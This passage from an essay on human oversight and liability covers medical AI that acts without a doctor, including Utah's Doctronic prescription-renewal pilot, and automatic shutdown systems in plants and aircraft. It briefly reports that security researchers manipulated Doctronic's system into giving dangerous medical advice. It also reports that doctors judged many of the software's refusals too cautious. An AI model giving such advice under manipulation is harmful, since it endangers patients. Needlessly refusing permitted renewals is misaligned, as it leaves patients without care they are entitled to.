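A commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's *Digest* tries to define what each party must do. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

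*B* < *P* × *L*

With invented numbers, suppose a hospital uses a program on 100,000 patients a year. Having a doctor check each result properly costs $40 and would prevent 10 serious injuries, each with a loss of $500,000:

- Burden per patient: $40
- Expected loss avoided per patient: (10 ÷ 100,000) × $500,000 = $50

Under the formula, skipping the check is negligent. If better software means the check would prevent only two injuries, the expected loss avoided falls to $10, and skipping it is no longer negligent. The formula therefore weakens the case for checking every result as the software improves, whatever the contract or the FDA's criteria assume about the doctor.

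Htin argues that the burden "approaches infinity" when software detects patterns that no human can see, which makes the formula useless for judging the doctor. This goes too far, because a doctor who can't see the pattern can often order another test, and the burden of doing that is finite.

The stronger part of the argument concerns who can take precautions most cheaply. If the developer could prevent the same 10 injuries by spending $300,000 on a warning for unreliable results, the cost would be $3 per patient instead of $40. Htin would impose duties on both the developer and the organisation that uses the software:

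- *The hospital* must design the doctor's role so that she can do it. She might record her own view before seeing the program's answer, see how certain the program is, and train on examples of its failures.
- *The developer* must show that the software is robust. If it causes harm that nobody can explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
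- *Both* must monitor the software after release and report serious failures and near misses to a central database. The developer must also correct faults once they are known.

In high-stakes uses, Htin would also hold a hospital in breach of its duty if it lacked certain aids, including maps of the data that influenced the result. Jabbour's experiment gives little reason to think such maps protect patients. A court would do better to ask whether the hospital had tested its arrangement and found that doctors caught more errors than they introduced.

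The presumption against developers would help patients who cannot prove how the software went wrong. However, a developer could rebut it largely with documents showing that it had followed the right process. A well-documented program can still miss two thirds of sepsis cases, so the standard should also require performance results from patients like those the hospital treats.

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm from a defect even if it had been careful. Htin prefers negligence, partly because strict liability might discourage innovation and open-source software. That is a real drawback, but negligence leaves an injured patient to argue about what reasonable care required, usually against two organisations with better lawyers. The proposed database would reduce this disadvantage. If forty hospitals had reported the same fault before the patient's injury, her lawyers could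 show that the developer should have corrected the fault without needing to understand the software themselves.

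## Medical AI that acts without a doctor's approval

A developer can't argue that a doctor made the final decision if no doctor did. Some medical systems already act without a doctor's approval. A program screens diabetic patients' eyes without a specialist, insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every few minutes, and a company in Utah is testing software meant to renew prescriptions by itself. People still make important decisions about these systems, but they make them before treatment, when they approve a product or set its limits, or afterwards, when they check a sample of cases.

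### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and patients may notice nothing until they begin to lose their sight. Many never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen diabetic patients for this damage in an ordinary doctor's office. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

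A staff member with a few hours' training takes two photos of each eye. If the photos are too poor, the software prompts the staff member to retake them. It then checks for damage such as tiny bleeds and reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, or that she should be tested again in 12 months. It doesn't choose a treatment, so its mistakes are limited to needless referrals and false reassurance.

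Michael Abràmoff, the eye doctor who founded the company, published the main trial with his colleagues in 2018. They recruited 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with the verdict of an expert reading centre, which had more detailed images. For the 819 patients with complete results:

- Patients with more than mild disease whom the software referred: 173 of 198, or 87.4 percent
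- Other patients whom it cleared: 556 of 621, or 89.5 percent

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have more than mild disease. At these rates the software would refer about 87 of them, along with 95 people who don't need a referral, so a specialist would examine 182 patients instead of 1,000. The specialist could correct the 95 false alarms, but nobody would check the 13 patients the software wrongly cleared until their next test a year later.

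The FDA made the main human decision when it accepted that error rate. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for a wrong result if the clinic used the product as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff has argued that a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs shouldn't be responsible for software that does. His company can accept liability more easily than most because the software has a single task and an expert can later check the photographs for visible disease. The company doesn't accept liability when a clinic gets a positive result and never refers the patient.

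### Insulin pumps that set the dose

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control the glucose in their blood. Too little insulin can cause a dangerous build-up of acid, and too much can leave a patient unconscious. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and software adjusts an insulin pump. Control-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts the patient's glucose half an hour ahead. It uses the prediction to raise, lower or stop the background flow of insulin, and can add a correction dose up to once an hour.

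The software gets a new reading every five minutes, so it makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. No doctor could approve each one, so a clinician sets the patient's usual background rate and how strongly the pump should respond to high glucose and to food. The patient enters her meals and can switch the automation off, which puts her on the loop while she is awake.

In a six-month trial published in 2019, 168 people used either Control-IQ, an automated insulin-dosing system, or a pump and sensor without the automation. The automated group's time in the recommended glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent of the day, while the other group's stayed at 59 percent. One patient in the automated group had a dangerous build-up of acid after the pump equipment failed, since dosing software can't help if the insulin doesn't reach the patient.

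Who pays for an error depends on where it arose. A clinician who enters ten times the right background rate may be negligent, and the manufacturer may be liable if the software miscalculates. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks most state-law claims over a device's design. Some automated insulin systems have this approval, and others reached the market by a different route. A patient harmed by a design flaw might therefore have a claim against one manufacturer but not another, even though patients have the same control over the dose with either system.

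### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic's software has more discretion than an insulin pump because it judges whether a treatment should continue at all. Utah's regulatory sandbox lets the state waive rules so that companies can test new technology. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

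The patient pays $4, proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in her health. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy. It must pass the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or a possible complication, or if the patient or pharmacist asks it to.

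The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals | When a doctor checks them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, for a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

Accounts of these checks differ. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the first phase as 250 renewals for each class of drug. The state's list has nine classes, so on that reading doctors might check 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company has said that 10 percent of cases are checked in the second phase, but the agreement requires a check of every case.

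The number matters because small reviews miss rare errors. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals:

- Chance that 250 checks include at least one: 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 percent
- Chance that 1,250 checks include at least one: 1 − 0.999¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 71 percent

If the service grew to 100,000 renewals a month, it would make about 100 such mistakes, and a 5 percent sample would probably include about five of them. That should be enough to reveal the fault and get it corrected. But nobody would review the other 95 patients' prescriptions, and even the five patients in the sample would learn of the mistake only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

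Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the software but sets no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's software on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

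### What the pilot has found

The pilot began in January 2026, and seven months later doctors were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and in 97 percent either the first doctor or a second one approved. For every 1,000 cases:

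- Renewals the software recommended: 720
- Approved by the first doctor: 91% × 720 ≈ 655
- Approved by either doctor: 97% × 720 ≈ 698
- Approved by neither: about 22

Doctors also judged 31 percent of the software's refusals too cautious, or about 87 of the remaining 280 cases. Doctronic has said it can adjust the software to approve more renewals. That would help patients who were refused unnecessarily, but the company would need to check that it didn't also lead to more unsafe approvals.

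*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the doctors were judging information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor checking its work might not learn of the stay either.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports less favorable later figures, from state data that journalists obtained on 2,317 requests up to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. Many requests may have ended before the software made any recommendation, which would explain why so few led to a renewal when it had recommended renewing 72 percent in the earlier results. The state has begun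 its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians.

Doctronic reports no adverse events in 600 renewals. Doctors checked renewals in the first phase, so the record is mostly evidence that the software is safe when a doctor checks its work. Even if no doctor had checked any of them, 600 renewals without harm would be compatible with serious harm in as many as one case in 200.

Some evidence also points to weaknesses that normal use might not reveal. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers manipulated the system behind the service into giving dangerous medical advice. State officials replied in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. However,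 someone seeking drugs to misuse or sell would have more reason to attack the software than an honest patient.

### Who pays for a wrong renewal

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover the state's losses, but it doesn't require malpractice insurance. Doctronic bought insurance anyway, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the policy explicitly covers the AI system. This makes a patient who wins a claim more likely to be paid.

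Doctronic's terms of service made this harder. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who paid $4 for a renewal and then spent a week in hospital with internal bleeding could have recovered at most $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. State officials later listed updated terms among the pilot's improvements, but critics writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms in medical cases, but patients may need a lawyer to learn this.

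Utah's agreement with Doctronic largely removes professional discipline. The state promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company follows the agreement. It also promised not to discipline a doctor whom the company names as the prescriber, provided the doctor only relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it.

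This protects the doctor from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also means that no individual has to answer to a licensing board for the renewal. The company answers to the state, which can cancel the pilot. However, the company is exempt from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic has promised to log every step of the software's decisions. Giving patients a right to see that log would help them find out what happened if a renewal went wrong.

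### The case for and against leaving out the doctor

The best argument for letting medical AI act without a doctor's approval is that it can improve access to care, and the best evidence comes from eye screening. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered 164 young people with diabetes either an immediate AI eye examination or a referral to a specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group within six months. The trial didn't measure whether anyone kept more of their sight, but patients have to see a specialist before the specialist can treat them.

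The access argument for Doctronic is plausible but less well supported. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum cites estimates that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals won't help people who forget their pills or can't afford them. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the service may exclude people who are uncomfortable with technology, and doesn't help those who discover at the pharmacy that their prescription has lapsed. The state acknowledged early in the pilot that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

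Doctors' main objection is that a renewal is also a chance to notice changes in the patient's condition. In April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. Officials refused, and *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) stated that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed the board's immediate concern but not its objection to the later phases.

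Critics in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Suppose a man takes a blood-pressure drug and his kidneys have begun to fail. He feels well, so his truthful answers to the software's questions all support renewing the prescription. A blood test at his local hospital shows the problem, but the software has no access to the result.

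The state replies that human renewals are often no better informed. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without studying each patient's tests, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. This is a fair reply to critics who compare the software with an ideal doctor. But the office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term disease, which is what Doctronic treats. An emergency refill is also meant to last only until the patient sees a doctor, while repeated automatic renewals could postpone that visit.

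The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a video appointment. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to accept one or the other, because a strict rule would shut out many people without a regular doctor. It defended this partly by saying that no drug on the list needed routine laboratory monitoring. That defence is weak because the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test.

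The office's proposals for riskier drugs are more convincing. Patients on the blood thinner apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current test results on file. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. This approach involves a doctor when her information is most likely to change the decision, while letting a patient renew an allergy spray without her.

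Software can also be more consistent than a tired doctor, because it can check for drug interactions at every renewal. But a fault in the software can affect every patient who uses it. In 2024, an update to Tandem's iPhone app made it crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the batteries of connected insulin pumps. The dosing algorithm worked as designed, but patients stopped receiving insulin when their pumps shut down. The FDA received reports of 224 injuries.

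As with driverless cars, a correction can also reach every user, but only after someone finds the fault. Releasing updates to a small group first and comparing that group's results with everyone else's would limit how many people are harmed before a fault is noticed.

### Whether the software needs a licence

It is unclear who has the authority to approve an AI prescriber. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that Doctronic's service meets the definition of a medical device in the FDA's guidance. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that the legality of AI prescribing is at least uncertain without such a law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)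 reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Bressman would license clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors, with common tests of competence before use and continued supervision afterwards. A licence designed for a general practitioner may be too broad for software that only renews prescriptions. A trial of that one task, like the trial the FDA examined for IDx-DR, would be more informative. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

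The range of tasks is growing. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state approved Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low risk but warns that approval of one use can quickly lead to much wider use. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe. Each addition should need its own evidence, because success with cholesterol pills shows little about how safely the software would handle insulin.

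### Hospitals, AI laboratories and Utah's draft law

Hospitals face a similar problem with AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks such as ordering tests and messaging patients. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the laboratories that build the most advanced models over who should control the agents and who should be responsible for them. Anderson said the healthcare provider is currently liable in most states, even though its clinicians may not know why an agent acted as it did. Hospitals also fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records.

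The hospital and the AI laboratory each control something the other can't. Suppose an agent tells a patient to stop her blood thinner before an operation that the surgeon has cancelled, and she has a stroke. If the hospital never connected the agent to its current surgical schedule, the hospital could most easily have prevented the mistake. If the agent had the schedule and ignored it, the laboratory is better placed to find out why and correct the model, but the hospital could still have required a nurse to approve any message about stopping a drug. A contract that makes one side pay in every case gives the other too little reason to prevent mistakes, as with indemnity clauses for decision support software.

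Anderson said Utah was considering shared liability, which the American Medical Association favours. He saw Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a sign that technology companies may accept part of the cost. The courts have offered little guidance because, as Mello points out, hardly any such cases have come before them.

On 24 November, Utah officials published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

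- *Assistive.* The system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must decide before it takes any clinical action.
- *Directive.* The system acts before a provider reviews the action, under an approved written protocol.
- *Integrated autonomous.* The system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

Meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before she receives it. By that definition, Doctronic would prescribe without meaningful review from its second phase onwards, even while doctors checked every renewal afterwards. The draft would hold the company responsible as a healthcare provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims. The state's AI office has asked for comments and describes the draft as "not set in stone".

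This would close the gap that the developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise* used, because a company that is legally responsible as the provider can't say the decision was someone else's. Courts would still have to choose a standard of care. If they compared the software with a careful doctor who had the patient's blood tests, Doctronic would have a strong financial reason to obtain those tests. If they instead compared it with a doctor clearing a queue of refill requests, the man with failing kidneys might lose his case.

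## Automatic shutdown systems in plants and aircraft

Medical AI that acts without a doctor's approval is new, but refineries, chemical plants and power stations have relied on automatic shutdown for decades. If the pressure in a reactor passes a set limit, a separate control system cuts off the feed without waiting for approval, and the operator often cannot stop it.

Speed is only one reason to automate shutdowns. A plant usually has a safe state, such as stopped and cooled, and an unnecessary shutdown costs money but seldom hurts anyone. Engineers can reduce the decision to a simple test, such as whether the pressure is above 12 bar, and thoroughly check the equipment that performs it. Operators also have a reason to hesitate. A shutdown may cost a refinery hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost production, and an operator who orders one because of a faulty gauge will have to explain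 it to her manager.

Aircraft are harder to protect with automatic shutdown than plants are, because they have no safe state in mid-air. An automatic system on an aircraft can therefore kill people by acting as well as by failing to act. People went against correct automatic protection at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and in a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, pilots failed to overcome an automatic function that was acting wrongly.

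### How a shutdown system works

The equipment that carries out a plant's automatic safety functions is called a safety instrumented system. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes it as a combination of sensors, logic solvers and final elements. In a reactor that may overheat, they work in sequence:

1. A sensor measures the pressure.
2. The logic solver, usually a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with the limit.
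3. The final element, usually a valve, closes and cuts off the feed.

A shutdown valve normally needs compressed air to stay open, so a spring closes it if the air supply or a cable fails. Many plants fit three sensors and shut down when any two detect danger, so one faulty sensor cannot cause an unnecessary shutdown or prevent a necessary one. If each sensor independently misses high pressure 1 time in 100, at least two of the three will miss it about 3 times in 10,000. The real figure is higher because the same dirt can block all three sensors.

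An automatic shutdown system has to be independent of the ordinary controls, since a failure of those controls often causes the danger. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a tank gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. A switch designed to work independently of the gauge should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody had fitted one, because the people who installed and maintained the switch did not understand how it worked. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

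The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) grades safety functions in a general standard, IEC 61508, and in one for process plants, IEC 61511, whose first edition was IEC's *Functional safety* (2003). The grade, or safety integrity level (SIL), depends on how often the function fails when the plant needs it:

| SIL | Chance of failure when needed | How much it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
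| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These limits apply to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. Functions that run continuously have separate limits, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

The chance that a shutdown device fails when needed depends on maintenance as well as design. A valve can rust in the open position and go unnoticed until the next test. For a single device, the average chance of failure is roughly the yearly rate of such hidden faults multiplied by the years between tests, divided by two. If a valve develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and staff test it every year, it fails about 1 time in 100 (0.02 × 1 ÷ 2). If a manager postpones the test until the fifth year,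 the chance of failure rises fivefold to about 1 in 20, even though the design is the same.

### Calculating how reliable the shutdown must be

Engineers often choose the grade by layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a hazard arises and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling once every ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to correct the problem in time 1 time in 10, and a relief valve fails 1 time in 100:

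- Explosions per year with these safeguards: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
- The company's target: 0.000001, or 1 in a million
- Highest acceptable chance that the automatic shutdown fails: 0.000001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

If the company does not count on the operator, explosions would happen 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year without the shutdown. The shutdown must then fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. Both limits fall on a boundary between two grades, so a cautious engineer would specify SIL 2 with the operator and SIL 3 without. The higher grade usually requires duplicate equipment and more testing, so a company saves money by assuming that its operators are reliable.

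People also set the target for how rare an accident must be. If the target is one explosion in a million years for each hazard, a site with 200 such hazards would expect one about every 5,000 years. Whoever accepts that figure decides, long before any alarm sounds, how much danger workers and neighbours live with.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. *LOPA and Human Factors* also requires each safeguard to be able to stop the accident, kept in working order and proven as reliable as the analysis assumes. Suppose the operator's alarm and the automatic shutdown share one sensor, which fails 1 time in 100. When it fails, the operator hears no alarm and the automatic shutdown doesn't close the valve, so only the relief valve remains. Sensor failures alone would therefore allow 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 explosions a year, ten times the target, however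 alert the operator is.

### How often operators fail to answer an alarm

The operator's failure rate of 1 in 10 is more a convention than a measurement. *LOPA and Human Factors* notes that human error rates are difficult to estimate and measure at a particular site, which is one reason some companies give operators no credit at all. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* contrasts a relief valve, which acts automatically, with an operator's response, which is subject to human error.

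Time is the most important factor in whether a control-room crew can diagnose an unusual event. In a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann assumed that a crew will fail to do so within one minute. The chance of failure falls to 1 in 10 after ten minutes and 1 in 100 after twenty. These figures come largely from expert judgement. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for assessing whether a 1 in 10 chance of failure is justified at a particular plant. The assessment covers how long the operator needs to decide and act, and other influences on performance.

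Simulator evidence suggests that a failure rate of 1 in 10 is reasonable for a clear emergency but much too optimistic for a confusing one. In an international study at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 crews of nuclear operators had to identify and isolate a leaking steam generator. One crew failed to do so in the time allowed when the signs were clear, and seven failed when a second fault hid the usual signs. If the operator in the reactor example failed half the time, the automatic shutdown would have to fail no more than 1 time in 500.

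Too many alarms can also overwhelm a competent operator. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, one every two to three seconds. Analysing each alarm separately would not reveal this problem.

Kosmowski (2009) considers safety functions that a human operator helps to carry out. If a shutdown requires an operator to press a button and she fails 1 time in 10, the whole function cannot reach even SIL 1, however reliable the valve is. Operators are still valuable because they can recognise a false alarm, correct a small problem before the plant has to shut down, and deal with dangers that the designers never considered. But they are not a good substitute for a fast, simple automatic shutdown.

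### Three Mile Island and the emergency cooling

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

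At Three Mile Island, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water escaping through a valve that had stuck open. The operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the reactor's core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

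The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that no instrument showed the operators whether water covered the core. They relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the system's pressure, and assumed that a high level there meant a covered core. But with the valve open, the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained to keep the tank from filling completely, so they acted to prevent that and uncovered the core without knowing it.

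More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission that investigated it concluded that the operators' actions were the main reason a minor fault became a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. After a similar event at an Ohio plant in 1977, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

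Elish developed the idea of a moral crumple zone partly from this accident. The operators had full power over the pumps but lacked accurate information. The people who designed the instruments and wrote the procedures controlled that information.

Preventing the operators from interfering with the pumps would have saved the core that day, but pumping water into an intact system indefinitely can also cause damage. In April 1979 the NRC instead required operators, in most cases, to leave the pumps running for at least 20 minutes and until the reactor's water was at least 50°F below its boiling point. Operators could still stop the pumps, but they first had to check a measurement directly relevant to the core's safety.

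### Überlingen and the contradictory instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system in which aircraft exchange signals about once a second. If they come too close, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute:

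| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Russian crew |
| 13 | The DHL crew reported its descent, but the controller did not take it in |
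| 8 | TCAS told the Russian crew to climb faster |

The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people aboard died, many of them schoolchildren.

The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to the crews. He worked for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, and was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians doing maintenance had switched off the main telephone lines and a visual warning of conflicts. His information about the aircraft was older than the data TCAS was using, and he had less time to act on it than TCAS did.

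Investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Russian crew's manual emphasised the controller's role, so the crew was not simply being disobedient when it followed the controller against TCAS. A Japan Airlines pilot had done the same near Japan in January 2001, narrowly missing another aircraft, and about 100 people were hurt. Japan asked the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, to clarify the rules, but it had not done so by the time of the Überlingen collision.

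Since November 2003, ICAO has required pilots to follow TCAS instructions even if a controller contradicts them, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that a crew is following TCAS must not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger is over. The rule makes sense because TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to the two crews. If one crew overrides its instruction, the other crew's correct response may lead to a collision, a risk that does not arise when an operator overrides a system in a single plant.

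### The Boeing 737 MAX and a four-second assumption

Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft handled differently from older 737s in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

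On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, but soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, MCAS also contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157.

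Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within about four seconds. It therefore rated an unintended activation in normal flight as less than hazardous, which made it easier to justify using a single sensor. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

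The NTSB also faulted the assumption because Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail moving by itself, but not to a failed sensor. On the real flights, the failed sensor also caused a stall warning and conflicting readings of speed and altitude. The pilots therefore had to diagnose the problem amid several alarms, much like the Halden crews whose usual signs were hidden.

In plant-safety terms, Boeing treated the pilots as a layer of protection and gave them more credit than the evidence supported. Estimates for control-room operators don't apply directly to pilots, who feel the aircraft move and train for sudden emergencies, but an engineer at a chemical plant would struggle to justify credit for a four-second response.

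Pilots could override MCAS, but an override that works only early or at low speed is much less useful than it looks in a manual. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash faced the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail's manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

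In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, summarised the cause of both crashes as pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That is at best part of the explanation, because even a pilot who knew all about MCAS would have had to counteract a function that relied on one faulty sensor. The redesign that US regulators approved in November 2020 changed the function itself. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Regulators also required simulator training.

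### When people should be able to override the machine

These accidents support different rules for different decisions:

| Situation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has a safe state, and a simple measurement shows the danger | Block people from cancelling the shutdown, but always let them start one | High pressure in a reactor |
| The automatic action is right at first but may do harm if it continues | Allow people to stop it once a stated measurement shows that this is safe | Emergency cooling |
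| Two machines coordinate their actions within seconds | Require people to follow the instruction unless it would endanger them | TCAS |
| The automatic action can itself cause a disaster | Limit its strength, and require an override that people can use in the time they have | MCAS |

The rule for the reactor gives the operator authority in one direction only. If she mistakenly starts a shutdown, the company loses some production. If she mistakenly cancels one, people may die. Suppose 90 of every 100 automatic shutdowns are false alarms that cost $500,000 each, and an operator could cancel 90 percent of them. If she also cancelled 5 percent of the ten necessary shutdowns, and no other safeguard worked:

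- Savings from false alarms: 90% × 90 × $500,000 = $40.5 million
- Disasters she allows: 5% × 10 = 0.5

If each disaster costs $500 million, she causes an expected loss of $250 million, not counting deaths, to save about $40 million. A relief valve that worked 99 times in 100 would reduce the loss to $2.5 million, and the override might then seem worth having. But comparing three sensors would also remove many false alarms, without depending on a hurried judgement.

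Even where operators are blocked from overriding a shutdown system, maintenance requires an exception, because staff cannot test a valve or replace a sensor without disabling part of the system. A sound procedure requires written approval from someone outside the production team, a time limit and a substitute safeguard. Without a time limit, a temporary bypass can easily become permanent, and the safety analysis will then assume a safeguard that no longer exists.

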